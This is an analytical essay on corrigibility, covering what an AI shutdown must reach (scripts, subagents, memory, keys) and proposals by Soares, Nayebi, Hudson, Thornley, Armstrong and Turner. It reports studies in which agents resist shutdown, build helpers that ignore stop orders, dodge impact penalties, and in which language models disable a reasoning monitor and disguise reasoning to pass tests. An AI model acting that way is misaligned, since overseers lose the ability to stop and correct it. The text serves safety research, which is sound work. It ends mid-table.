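# What a shutdown must reach: the system boundary in corrigibility

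## What keeps running when the model stops

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept or assist correction by its authorised overseers, including shutdown. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the notion in *Corrigibility* (2015) because they expected capable systems to lack it by default. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running and keeps that goal. A system that pursues its goal competently therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off or rewriting it, even if nobody designed it to want to survive.

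The shutdown problem is a small version of this difficulty. Designers want an agent that does its job, stops when they press a button, and doesn't try to influence whether they press it. Suppose they give the agent a fixed score for shutting down after a press. If the score is too low compared with what the agent expects from carrying on, it gains by keeping people away from the button, and if the score is too high, it gains by alarming them into pressing it. Soares and colleagues proved both results in a simple model. They found no scheme that met all their requirements, including that any agents the first one builds must also obey shutdown commands.

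What an order to stop must reach is a separate question from whether the agent will obey it. The 2015 paper raises this question near its end. An agent on a single computer could save its state and cut the power, but an agent that has begun to put up a building has no such simple way to stop. Ordinary software agents now pose a similar difficulty because they start programs, keep notes and pass work to other agents. Somebody has to set the system boundary, which separates what a stop or correction should reach from what it should leave alone. Legislators face this question too. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. How much such a law requires depends on how it defines the system.

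### The parts of an agent

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* defines an agent, at its simplest, as a model plus a harness. A model checkpoint is a file containing one saved set of a model's learned parameters. It does nothing until a computer loads it and starts a running copy. Many copies can run from the same checkpoint at once, each working on a different task.

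The harness is the software that connects a running copy of the model to tools, files and accounts. It repeatedly sends text to the model, receives an action the model has chosen (such as a command to run), carries it out and sends back the result. A tool is any program or service the harness can call in this way. Many tools require a credential, which is a key, token or password that lets a program use an account or service.

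Persistent memory is the notes, files or records that an agent saves in one session and reads in a later one. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers had two weeks to probe agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that stores memory in text files. The agents could edit all of these files and the files containing their own operating instructions.

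A subagent is an agent that another agent creates or assigns to do part of its work. It need not have less authority than its parent. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI). In all 45 runs, the subagent could write outside its assigned folder if and only if its parent could.

"Descendant" is the wider term, covering any program, scheduled job or agent that an agent started, directly or through others, and that can act without it. In *Quine* (2026), for example, every agent runs as an ordinary operating-system process. A parent can wait for its child to finish or continue working while the child runs in the background. Either way, the child receives a copy of the parent's environment variables, settings in which programs often store their keys.

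Some of these parts last much longer than others. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) treats the agent's identity record, its memory and its body of code, prompts and tools as the part that persists, and the model, the harness and the host computer as the part that runs it. Under this division, an owner can replace the model and still have the same agent. A stop order aimed at the model would then remove one of the agent's most replaceable components.

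### A database migration

A company might have an agent move its customer records from an old database to a new one. On Monday the engineers approve the agent's plan. The agent writes a script to copy the records in batches, then starts it in the background, where it will run for about three days. The script marks each batch as locked while copying it, so that nobody changes a record halfway through, and unlocks it afterwards. The agent also schedules a job that compares the two databases at two o'clock every night and sends any pair of records that don't match to the model for a decision.

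The agent delegates testing of the new database to an agent that another firm runs, and saves notes for its own next session on how far the copying has got and which old fields match which new ones. It has also written an access key into the copying script, because the script must log in to both databases.

On Tuesday afternoon an engineer notices that the copied records have day and month swapped in every date of birth, and orders the agent to stop.

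### Ending the model's computation

At least one large developer has built a shutdown that acts only on the model. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that authorises the research jobs in which its models run. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the procedure. Each job gets an identifier and sends it with every request for model output, and the engine that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone terminates the job, the engine starts rejecting its requests within 35 seconds, according to OpenAI. The company put the check in the engine because research code is scattered and changes often, while the engines share a few uniform paths. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process itself may keep running, but without further output from the model.

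In the migration, the running copy stops at once, and any plan that existed only in its working text disappears. The checkpoint file stays where it was, and other customers' copies of it keep running.

The harness finishes its current command, then stops when its request to the model for the next one gets no response. Any subagents inside the company stop in the same way if the order also covers their requests, but they keep working if it ended only the parent's running copy. The nightly job still starts at two o'clock, because the scheduler doesn't need a model. It compares the databases and gets stuck at the first pair of records that disagree. On a night with no disagreements it would finish normally, and nobody watching it could tell that the model was gone. OpenClaw's "heartbeats", which prompt an agent every thirty minutes to look for anything that needs attention, would also fire and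 get no response. Parts waiting for the model may resume work when somebody restores access to it.

The background script keeps running because it doesn't call the model. It will go on copying wrong dates until it finishes the last batch on Thursday. A user's bug report, *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, describes a similar real case in the Cursor code editor, where test programs that an agent had started kept running and using the processor heavily after the user closed the editor.

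A stop command aimed at the process itself can also fail. When Li and colleagues had Claude Code stop a background task, its stop tool reported success and deleted the task from its list, but the process kept running in all five runs. With so few runs, the true failure rate could be as low as 57 per cent, and Codex CLI ended its task cleanly in the same test, so this is a fault in one version of one product. It is still a serious fault, because an engineer who relies on the report won't check whether the process is still running.

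The agent at the other firm also continues. Its model, harness and credentials belong to that firm, and the company's order never reaches them.

The key and the notes are not running processes, so there is nothing to halt, and both outlast the model. Until somebody revokes the key at the database, it works for the script and for anyone else who reads the script. Finding every such key can be hard. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026) describes a token that an agent shares with two other automations, where nobody can say which permissions belonged to the agent. The notes go unused until the next session. In all three products that Li and colleagues tested, text that an agent had written to a memory file reappeared in the model's input at the start of the next session. The company's next session would therefore begin with notes that describe the swapped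 dates as the correct layout, whichever checkpoint it used.

Stopping the harness along with the model removes more, but only what exists in working memory. According to Cloudflare's developer guide *long running agents*, an agent loses its in-memory variables, timers and open network requests, among other things, when the platform unloads it, but its stored data and schedules survive. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes a similar division for teams of agents in earlier releases of Claude Code. Ending a session destroyed the teammates' processes and shared working state, but an optional memory folder for subagents persists between conversations.

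Stopping the model can also start new work. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) gives the example of a program that launches a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Engineers usually build such watchdogs to restart something that has crashed. If the migration had one, the engineer's order might trigger it to restart the copying from the last completed batch.

### Three kinds of descendant

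The script and the nightly job are approved and recorded descendants. The engineers approved them on Monday, and the plan lists them, so anyone who has the plan knows what to look for.

The testing agent is a descendant delegated to another operator. The company knows the agent exists and can ask the other firm to halt it, but that firm decides whether and when to do so. The firm may also have passed part of the testing on to agents the company doesn't know about.

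Suppose the script had stalled on Monday night and the agent had started a second copy without telling anyone. That copy is an unauthorised child process, meaning one that no overseer approved. It probably appears in a record, because operating systems list running processes and which process started each one, but being listed doesn't make it approved. An engineer who works from Monday's plan will stop the original script and miss the copy.

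None of this requires a hostile agent. The Cursor user mentioned an agent that retried tests when they hung, as a person might have done. It is harder to say how often agents leave such things behind. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied seldom used scheduled jobs or heartbeats to act on their own initiative, even when told to act autonomously. But both mechanisms were buggy for part of the trial, and the models date from early 2026, so the finding is weak evidence about agents now in use.

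### Stopping and correcting

Stopping a system ends its activity, while correcting it changes what it will do next or repairs what it has already done. Corrigibility covers both, and Soares and colleagues call shutdown "a brute form of correction", but either can happen without the other.

Even if the engineer finds and halts both scripts on Tuesday, the nightly job and the testing agent, thousands of customer records will still have the wrong date of birth. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* makes the general point that halting further changes to customer records does not correct the changes already made. The notes will also still be wrong, and a better-trained checkpoint would not change them. Correcting the migration means changing the field layout in the script, repairing the copied records and rewriting the notes. The engineer could change the layout between two batches and let the copying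 continue.

Stopping can also cause damage. If the script dies in the middle of a batch, the customers in that batch stay locked, and nobody can update their records. A halt between batches leaves the company in a safe state, meaning the system can stay halted without causing further harm. Soares and colleagues raised the same worry with their example of a half-finished building. Heavy machinery that halts the moment the signal arrives may endanger people nearby, but taking down what the agent has built would keep parts of the agent active for hours or days. An agent's absence can cause harm too. Help Net Security describes a hypothetical agent that keeps a customer record up to date for a renewal system that reads it every Monday. Some weeks after the company deletes the agent, the renewal system sends a quote based on stale data.

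### Five places to draw the boundary

There are five broad answers to where the system boundary lies.

- **Succession:** the system is the agent together with the agents it builds or appoints, and a corrigible agent creates only successors that accept shutdown as it does.
- **Influence:** the system extends as far as the agent's continuing effect on events, whichever programs carry that effect, and overseers set limits on the effect itself.
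- **Descent:** the system is everything that the agent started, directly or through others.
- **Means of acting:** the system is whatever depends on a given set of credentials, computing power and network access, and overseers stop it by withdrawing them.
- **Authority:** the system is the set of components that the same people have the power to stop, so its extent depends on who that is, for instance the vendor of a piece of software or the customer who runs it.

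## Agents whose successors also accept shutdown

If every agent passes on the disposition to accept shutdown and correction to the agents it creates, every later agent will have it, however many there are. Overseers then don't need a list of the original agent's helpers.

The case for making agents pass on a disposition to accept shutdown is strongest where they start helpers faster than people can list them, because an inherited disposition, unlike a list, needs no updating. Soares and colleagues included inheritance in their definition of corrigibility because a system that has built subsystems or rewritten itself may be very hard to correct without its cooperation. Hudson (2026) adds in *Corrigibility Transformation* that a corrigible agent has little value if it replaces itself with a more capable agent that isn't corrigible.

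Making a successor accept shutdown also takes little work if the agent does it when creating the successor. In the database migration, the agent could have added a few lines to its copying script to check for a stop order before each batch. The engineer's order on Tuesday would then have halted the script between batches, with no customer records locked, and the engineer would not have had to find the process. The order would also have halted an unapproved second copy, because the copy would run the same code.

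The agent needs a reason to write those lines, however, and researchers have found it surprisingly hard to supply one.

### A model with one button

Soares and colleagues stated the problem in a model with three steps. The agent takes an action, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which they did and takes a second action. The agent chooses both actions to maximize the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for how events turn out.

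The programmers start with two such scores. One of them, called N here, is their first attempt at describing the job they want done, and it may contain mistakes. The other, S, rewards shutting down. They want to combine N and S into a single score, U, that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring a press about.
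4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it maximises N.

The requirement about subagents and successors changes what S has to measure. In the simplest version of the model, S depends only on whether the agent's last action counts as a shutdown. An agent could then get the highest score by switching off its own hardware while a successor it built in the first step keeps running. To prevent this, S must also take account of the first action and give a low score to an agent that built something nobody can stop. The system boundary enters the model through S, because anything that S penalises for running after the shutdown button is pressed lies inside the boundary. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers already have a suitable S, and they call that assumption unrealistic.

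### Why compensation fails

A fixed score for shutting down gives the agent a reason either to prevent a press or to cause one. Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong devised and that he and his co-authors adapted for the 2015 paper, replaces the fixed score with one that adjusts to what the agent has done. If *a* is the agent's first action, then:

U = N, if nobody presses the button

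U = S + f(a), if somebody presses it

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

E[…] is the expected value given the conditions after the bar. The first part of the correction f adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second part subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent still shuts down after a press because f is by then a constant, and only S can vary with its second action.

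After a press, the agent expects to receive E[S | press, a] from S. The second part of the correction f subtracts exactly that amount, leaving E[N | no press, a], which is also what the agent expects if nobody presses the button. Since both cases are worth the same, the chance of a press doesn't affect how the agent ranks its first actions. It ranks them only by how well they score on N if the button isn't pressed.

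That removes the agent's motive to spend resources influencing the button, but also any motive to build helpers that can be stopped. Suppose the agent can write one of two helpers. The first has no stop function and is worth 10 on N. The second checks for stop orders, which slows it slightly, so it is worth 9.9. S is 0 if everything halts after a press and −1,000 if the helper keeps running.

| | Helper without a stop function | Helper with a stop function |
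|---|---|---|
| N, if nobody presses | 10 | 9.9 |
| S, after a press | −1,000 | 0 |
| Correction f | 1,010 | 9.9 |
| S + f, after a press | 10 | 9.9 |

Even if the agent is 99 per cent sure that somebody will press the button, it writes the helper that nobody can stop. Making the penalty in S a thousand times larger doesn't help, because the correction grows by the same amount. Soares and colleagues proved this for any advantage on N, however small, and any harm on S, however large. In their example, the agent writes the software that controls heavy machinery on a construction project. It would not use even a moment of computing time to make the machines halt safely on command.

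The rest of their paper confirms this and traces the failure to the requirements themselves. An agent that behaves exactly like an N-maximiser until somebody presses the button must take the extra 0.1, because an N-maximiser would. The requirement that the agent otherwise maximise N, read strictly, therefore contradicts the requirement that its helpers obey shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues leave open how much performance the agent should give up to keep its helpers stoppable. They do reject "at all costs", because an agent that followed that rule might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

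Armstrong's version of indifference avoids the failure with helpers, but agents that use it act as though they held false beliefs and may take bad gambles. The version in the 2015 paper has a related fault, because its agent acts as if the button will never be pressed. For example, suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails, and the agent can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the agent values the toss at 10 with the arm and 5 without it, and it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might fix this. They are less hopeful about the helpers, because the method compensates the agent for whatever it would lose in a shutdown, including any loss from having built something that won't stop.

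Defining the system boundary correctly isn't enough. Even if the programmers wrote an S that covered every script and subagent, an agent with this utility function would still disregard S when choosing what to build.

### Writing inheritance into the rules

One response is to stop offsetting the shutdown score and give safety so much weight that no gain on the job can outweigh it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this in a version of the off-switch game, a model in which an assistant and a human take turns and either may lack information about the situation. In each round, the assistant can bypass the off switch and act immediately, propose an action and wait for the human's answer, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or turns the assistant off.

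The assistant's score in each round is a weighted sum of five utilities, listed here from the largest weight to the smallest:

1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without it or for switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a loss for any change to the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the assistant tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
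4. **Caution:** a loss of up to 1, depending on how far an action changes what could still be achieved on a range of other goals.
5. **The task:** a score between −B and B for doing the job well.

Nayebi sets minimum gaps between the weights, so that the best possible result on the task can't make up for acting without approval, telling a lie or taking an action with a large side effect. With these weights, the assistant's best policy in a one-round game is always to wait, tell the truth and minimize its impact.

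In the multi-round version of the game, the assistant can choose a "spawn" action, which starts a new process from source code, model weights or a prompt. A copying script would therefore count as a spawned process, just as a second language model would. The state of the game includes a description of every active subagent. Nayebi's definition of corrigibility for this version has four conditions. C1 requires the game to enter a shutdown state if either party chooses OFF. C2 forbids the assistant to interfere with the switch or to increase the expected loss of human control. C3 requires every subagent the assistant spawns to satisfy C1, C2 and C3 in all future rounds. C4 requires the assistant to do its job as well as it can while meeting the other three conditions.

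C3 is the inheritance requirement in recursive form. It reaches a subagent's subagent, and the ones after that, without naming any of them.

Nayebi's Theorem 3 concerns assistants that have learned the five utilities imperfectly or that plan imperfectly. It gives an upper bound on the probability that, at some point in T rounds, the assistant acts without approval, switches itself off, lies, or incurs a loss on caution. The bound is zero if there are no learning or planning errors.

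Nayebi defines the spawn action so that every new process gets the same five utilities as its parent. The assistant never has to choose between a stoppable helper and a better one that can't be stopped, so the theorem doesn't show that it would choose the stoppable one. The list of failures also doesn't include creating a bad helper. Suppose the assistant truthfully proposes a helper, waits, and gets approval, and the helper later ignores stop orders. That breaks C3, but the assistant has done nothing on the list unless the caution score happens to register the helper. The migration could go wrong this way, since the engineers approved the script on Monday and may never have asked whether it checks for stop orders. Nayebi does consider attackers who overwrite the inherited values, and proves that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever break the conditions.

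The inherited utilities also don't determine how far a stop reaches. Once either party chooses OFF, the game enters a state it never leaves, and nobody, including the subagents, makes another move. In the migration, this would be equivalent to a switch that halts the script, the nightly job and the other firm's testing agent at the same instant. The model assumes that somebody has already solved the practical problem of getting an order from the assistant to all of its descendants.

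The workshop version of Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in February 2026, models shutdown more realistically in the one-round game by having the agent stay off while its environment continues to change. Shutdown therefore halts subagents if they belong to the agent but not if they belong to the environment. The definition of the longer game lists subagents separately from the environment but still doesn't state what happens to them after OFF.

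### How far ahead the guaranteed agent can look

Even for the failures it covers, Theorem 3 applies to a narrower range of agents than its statement suggests, because of the discount factor, γ. This factor sets how much the assistant cares about later rounds. A reward one round away is multiplied by γ, a reward two rounds away by γ², and so on.

The proof takes an assistant that misbehaves in some round and compares it with one that behaves properly in that round but otherwise follows the same rules. Good behaviour gains at least a certain margin in the round itself. It may also change everything that happens later, and in the worst case the later rounds lose up to

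ε₀ = 2Mγ / (1 − γ)

where M is the largest score that a single round can give. With α₁ to α₅ as the weights of the five utilities, M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The argument works only if the margin is larger than ε₀ for each kind of misbehaviour.

For caution, the margin is Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅, where c is the smallest loss above zero that the caution utility can record. The limit on γ follows in a few steps:

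- The caution utility never records a loss greater than 1, so c is at most 1 and Δ₃ is less than α₄.
- The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ are all larger than α₄, so M is more than 4α₄.
- ε₀ is therefore more than 8α₄γ / (1 − γ).
- For Δ₃ to exceed ε₀, α₄ must exceed 8α₄γ / (1 − γ), which means that 1 − γ > 8γ.
- Hence γ must be less than 1/9.

The other margins lower the limit on γ further. The margin for waiting is Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅. Since α₃ and α₄ must both exceed ε₀, Δ₁ can exceed ε₀ only if α₁ is more than 2ε₀. M is then more than 5ε₀, and γ must be less than 1/11. If the caution utility can record losses as small as 0.1, the simpler calculation for caution alone already requires γ to be less than 1/81.

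The appendix to Nayebi's full version derives a much looser limit of 1/3 for the case where c is 1, by increasing α₄ and comparing the growth of Δ₃ with that of ε₀. But the appendix also requires α₄ to stay below the three larger weights, so a designer who keeps increasing α₄ must increase them too, and each of them adds to M. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, which means limiting the size of the reward in any one round. Clipping can't extend this proof to a γ of 1/2 or more. If every round's reward lies between −C and C, good behaviour in one round gains at most 2C, while the worst-case loss afterwards is 2Cγ / (1 − γ), which is at least as large for these values of γ.

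An agent with a γ of 1/11 values a reward two rounds away at less than 1 per cent of the same reward now. If each batch of customer records took one round, the agent would have almost no incentive to finish the migration.

The ceiling on the probability of failure also rises steeply with the number of rounds. It is the product of a term for the learning and planning errors, a term for the margins, and the sum

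1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

With γ at 1/12, this sum is 157 for three rounds, 22,621 for five and about 5.6 billion for ten. A ceiling above 1 carries no information, so the product of the other two terms would have to be less than one in 5.6 billion for the theorem to guarantee anything about ten rounds. The sum grows this quickly because a short-sighted assistant loses very little by misbehaving in a late round, and a small planning error can hide that loss. With γ at 0.99, the sum for ten rounds would be only about 10.5, but the condition on the margins doesn't allow γ to be that high.

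The sum underestimates the problem when the assistant uses copies of itself as helpers, because the theorem covers only the first assistant's failures. Each copy would make its own learning and planning errors. If a hundred agents each had the same upper bound on their probability of failure, the bound on the probability that at least one fails could be a hundred times as high.

The theorem also includes a guarantee against gradual loss of human control, but it rules out very little. It represents lost control as a number from 0 to 1 and limits the probability that this number ever exceeds a chosen level. Over ten rounds, that limit is above 95 per cent for every level below 1.

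The conditions are sufficient for the proof, but failing to meet them does not mean that an agent with Nayebi's five utilities would behave badly. An agent that looks far ahead might still wait for approval every time. But the theorem gives no assurance about an agent that plans over days and starts helpers along the way, the case where inheritance matters most. The workshop version keeps the same condition on the margins and refers readers to the full version for the proofs. The full version presents the framework as implementable and suggests how to measure each utility in a language model, but the workshop version says the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

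### A penalty for helpers that nobody can stop

Hudson leaves the agent free to build any helper and changes what it gains by doing so. The basic method, the corrigibility transformation, turns an ordinary goal into one that accepts updates, where an update can be a new goal or a shutdown. It first gives the agent the ability to refuse updates at no cost. It then replaces the agent's reward with a new one:

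new reward = Q(s, a, refusing updates) + δ, if the agent accepts updates

Here Q is the total future reward that the original goal would bring if the agent took action *a* in situation *s* while refusing updates, and δ is a small bonus. If the agent refuses, it gets the same amount without the bonus. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses an action and gives no weight to later rewards, so it has no reason to protect itself to collect them.

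Hudson illustrates the method with an agent that must reach a target on a grid. The direct path crosses a tile that may trigger a request to shut down, and a button off to one side disables such requests. An agent that can refuse requests without penalty has no use for the button, because the detour only wastes time. Its best plan under the original goal is to walk straight to the target and refuse any request. The new reward gives the direct path the same high value even if the agent accepts the request, and adds the bonus for accepting. The agent therefore takes the direct path and lets people stop it.

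By itself, this would make the problem with helpers worse. The agent could refuse updates to itself but not to its helpers, so a helper that accepts shutdown would lose value whenever overseers were likely to stop it. Hudson's extension, the recursive corrigibility transformation, lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of every agent descended from it. The stoppable helper from the earlier example is then worth its full 9.9 in the calculation, but the other helper is still worth 10.

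Before applying the transformation, Hudson subtracts a fixed penalty from the value of every action that creates an agent whose goal isn't recursively corrigible. The penalty must be larger than the gap between the best and worst values that Q can take. If those values run from 0 to 10, a penalty of 11 reduces the value of building the unstoppable helper from 10 to −1, so the agent builds the stoppable one. Hudson proves that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible, meaning that an agent with this goal accepts updates and has a reason to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible.

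This settles the conflict that Soares and colleagues found between doing the job as well as possible and keeping helpers stoppable. The agent keeps helpers stoppable, however much worse it does the job. By Hudson's theorem, the agent also loses no performance as long as nobody requests an update, but performance here means the score on the goal with the penalty already included. The agent has given up 0.1 by the original goal, and would give up 9 if the only stoppable helper were worth 1.

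The agent avoids the endless checking that worried Soares and colleagues because its designers tell it in advance which actions create incorrigible agents. Hudson acknowledges that the proof assumes the set of such actions is known, and the paper doesn't attempt a full definition of which actions create new agents. Armstrong has doubted whether anyone can define a subagent precisely. For the near future, Hudson suggests approximating the set as actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

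That approximation would miss every helper in the migration, because the agent there trains nothing. It writes a script, schedules a nightly job and passes the testing to another firm's agent, so it would incur no penalty even if none of the three could be stopped. Designers could widen the set to include starting any process, but the penalty would then also apply to stoppable helpers, and a coding agent would incur it with almost every command. To get the set right, designers would need to know which processes will obey a stop order, so they would again have to inspect the helpers one by one.

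Gaps in the set matter because the agent can gain from them. A helper that the designers forgot to include is still worth 10, so the agent will choose it over the one worth 9.9. Soares and colleagues had already considered an explicit penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons and found it unsatisfactory for this reason. They preferred to design a system that doesn't want to resist, rather than one that wants to but can't. Hudson's basic transformation follows that advice for updates to the agent itself, but the penalty on creating agents does not, because an agent can still gain the extra 0.1 by finding an action outside the set.

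The agents in Hudson's three experiments could not create other agents. In a grid world like the one described above, the tile sent a shutdown request 90 per cent of the time. Agents trained with the transformation accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 per cent of runs in the two layouts where an official request could arrive. Agents trained with the other methods accepted it in less than 10 per cent. In a second grid world, agents gathered fruit and received an update after picking certain unripe ones. Those trained with the transformation accepted between 95 and 98 per cent of the updates, depending on how much fruit there was. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates accepted nearly as many where fruit was plentiful (96 per cent) but fewer where it was scarce (74 per cent).

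The third experiment used three language models and applied the idea through the prompt alone. The models had to pass coding tests that no honest solution could pass, while a monitor that they could switch off read their reasoning. They switched it off in 73 per cent of cases when their goal was to pass the tests without getting caught, and in 1 per cent with the transformed goal. However, the prompt for the transformed goal told them to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the fall is partly due to the models following a direct instruction. Attempts to disguise their reasoning, which the prompt did not forbid as directly, also fell from 17 per cent to almost none.

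### Copies, hired agents and hidden helpers

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from a different kind of agent, one that has preferences only between histories of the same length. It may prefer one way of working until Thursday to another, but it has no preference between stopping on Tuesday and stopping on Thursday. Thornley calls such an agent neutral about when it stops, so it won't give up anything to delay a shutdown.

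Thornley concedes that it is hard to ensure that these agents always prefer to create subagents that people can shut down, but he offers two replies. First, an agent can easily make an exact copy of itself by copying its parameters, and the copy will also be neutral. An equally capable helper that is not neutral would be much harder to make, because the agent would probably have to train it and would then face the problem of getting the helper to do what the agent wants. Second, overseers could watch for that kind of training more easily than for every possible way of resisting shutdown.

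This argument is good for helpers that run from the same checkpoint as their parent, which is the simplest way to make a subagent, but it is weaker for the other things agents start. A copying script has no preferences about when it stops, so it halts on command only if somebody wrote it to do so. The other firm's testing agent already exists, so hiring it requires no training, and the company's agent may know nothing about its disposition.

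Thornley's second reply is that a neutral agent won't sacrifice anything to hide its subagents, because hiding them is a way to delay shutdown and it doesn't care about that. People should therefore be able to notice the subagents and step in. This reply only covers concealment that requires a sacrifice. A process can also become hidden without one, as when Claude Code's stop tool deleted a background task from its list while the process kept running. An agent could leave a process out of sight in the same way without meaning to, and overseers would then have to rely on their records.

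Neutrality also gives the agent little reason to resist an instruction to build only stoppable helpers. An agent that wanted to make as much money as possible would object if unstoppable helpers earned more. A neutral agent expects that people who shut down its helpers will shut it down too, and it is indifferent to when that happens. But somebody has to give the instruction and train the agent to follow it correctly. Without that instruction, the agent may well build whatever is easiest, and an agent that pursues a target is probably easier to build than a neutral one. Thornley accepts that a fully corrigible agent would do better here, but he doubts that current training proposals would reliably produce one. He would rather begin with agents that are merely willing to shut down.

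Hudson objects that Thornley's approach can reduce performance and doesn't guarantee corrigibility. An agent that compares only histories of equal length must also compare those in which it keeps running after a shutdown command. According to Hudson, the agent treats even a very small chance of continuing to run as certain. It could then prepare for an outcome that will almost never happen, perhaps by creating a helper that ignores shutdown commands. Hudson makes the objection in a single sentence and gives no worked example, so it is hard to judge how often such an agent would go wrong. If the objection holds, the fault resembles the one in utility indifference, where the agent plans as though nobody will ever press the button.

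## Limiting influence instead of listing subagents

Hudson's penalty works only if designers can say in advance which actions create an agent. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong (2015) doubted that anyone could, and suggested limiting how much an agent influences events by any route. He wrote that switching off an AI achieves little once it has created subagents to carry out its task, even though an off button is trivial to install and designers can give the AI a motive to let people press it. Even an AI that wants to shut itself down has no reason to shut down its subagents too.

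Other restrictions fail in the same way. Suppose an AI must reach a goal within a fixed amount of computing time. It can use some of that time to create a subagent with the same goal and no time limit. Similarly, an AI that may only answer questions from inside a sealed computer can stay there while it plans a copy of itself that runs outside it.

Forbidding subagents outright would require a definition of a subagent, which Armstrong found almost impossible to write. He asks whether the term covers a company, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. The best definition he had found was a reactive intelligence that can plan, but an AI could get around that by programming its subagents not to react in whatever way the definition describes.

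A limit on influence doesn't need a definition of a subagent. The agent may create subagents and leave them running, but their effects count against the limit as its own do. In the database migration, the swapped dates would count whether the agent copied them itself, left the work to a script or hired another firm. The limit also changes what the agent does before a stop order, so anything still running afterward can do less.

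Armstrong thought the most promising version was to motivate the AI to erase every trace of its existence, since a running subagent would be a trace. That would not suit the migration, because the company wants to keep the new database. He also warned that limits on influence might not be robust. If the definition of influence had a gap, the subagents would still exist and could exploit it.

### Measuring what an agent could do

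The migration has to change every customer record, so a limit on the number of changes would penalise the job itself. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead measures how far an action changes what the agent could achieve on other goals, a method called attainable utility preservation.

"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" starts from the fact that designers often specify a goal wrongly and correct it later. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment. Nobody knows beforehand what the corrected goal will be, but broken equipment gets in the way of many goals. An agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one.

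The designers choose some auxiliary goals, numbered 1 to n. The penalty for taking action *a* in situation *s* is:

penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

Here Q₁(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect on the first auxiliary goal if it took action *a* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent then maximises:

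new reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

R is the reward for the actual job, and λ sets how strict the penalty is. The scale is usually the sum of the Q values for doing nothing, so that the penalty doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary goals.

Suppose the migration agent considers deleting the old database, and two auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Deletion would reduce one goal to 0, because it requires the old records, and leave the other at 10. The penalty is 10 and the scale is 20. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, deletion lowers the agent's reward by about 0.34. If finishing the job is worth 1, the agent would delete the database only if it couldn't finish the job otherwise.

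The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses because counting only losses would not penalize an agent for escaping shutdown. An agent can achieve nothing once people have switched it off, so escaping increases its abilities compared with doing nothing and being switched off.

Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. In one, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the off switch. An agent with the full penalty left the switch alone and passed the other four tests. A version whose penalty counted only losses also passed those four but disabled the switch. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce careful behaviour.

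A version that looked only one step ahead also disabled the switch. The agent could still disable the switch after one step of doing nothing, so disabling it immediately seemed to change very little. For a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step spent running, the measured difference was 1, whereas the difference between continuing to run and shutting down is 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in the tests. The full version compares what would follow if the agent did nothing for several more steps, so its measurement includes the effect of the shutdown.

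The agents in these grids could move in four directions or wait. None of them could build another agent.

### A helper that the penalty doesn't count

The Q values measure what the agent could do but not what its helpers could do. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how an agent can use this to get around the penalty. In its example, an agent earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The single auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, which stands for a dangerous capability. Each turn, the penalty compares the agent's ability to reach the red button with the ability it would have had if it had never acted.

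That ability depends only on distance. An agent *d* moves from the red button can score γᵈ on the auxiliary goal, where γ is the discount factor. Armstrong leaves γ open, so this example uses 0.9. The agent starts eight moves away, so its ability is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. A short route to the blue button takes nine turns and passes right beside the red one. A long route takes 28 turns and stays at least eight moves from the red button. The agent can also stay where it is, spend, say, five turns building a second robot from nearby parts, and send that robot along the short route. The table counts only gains in ability, to keep the arithmetic simple.

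| | Agent takes short route | Agent takes long route | Helper takes short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns until a robot reaches the blue button | 9 | 28 | 14 |
| Discounted reward for the job | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
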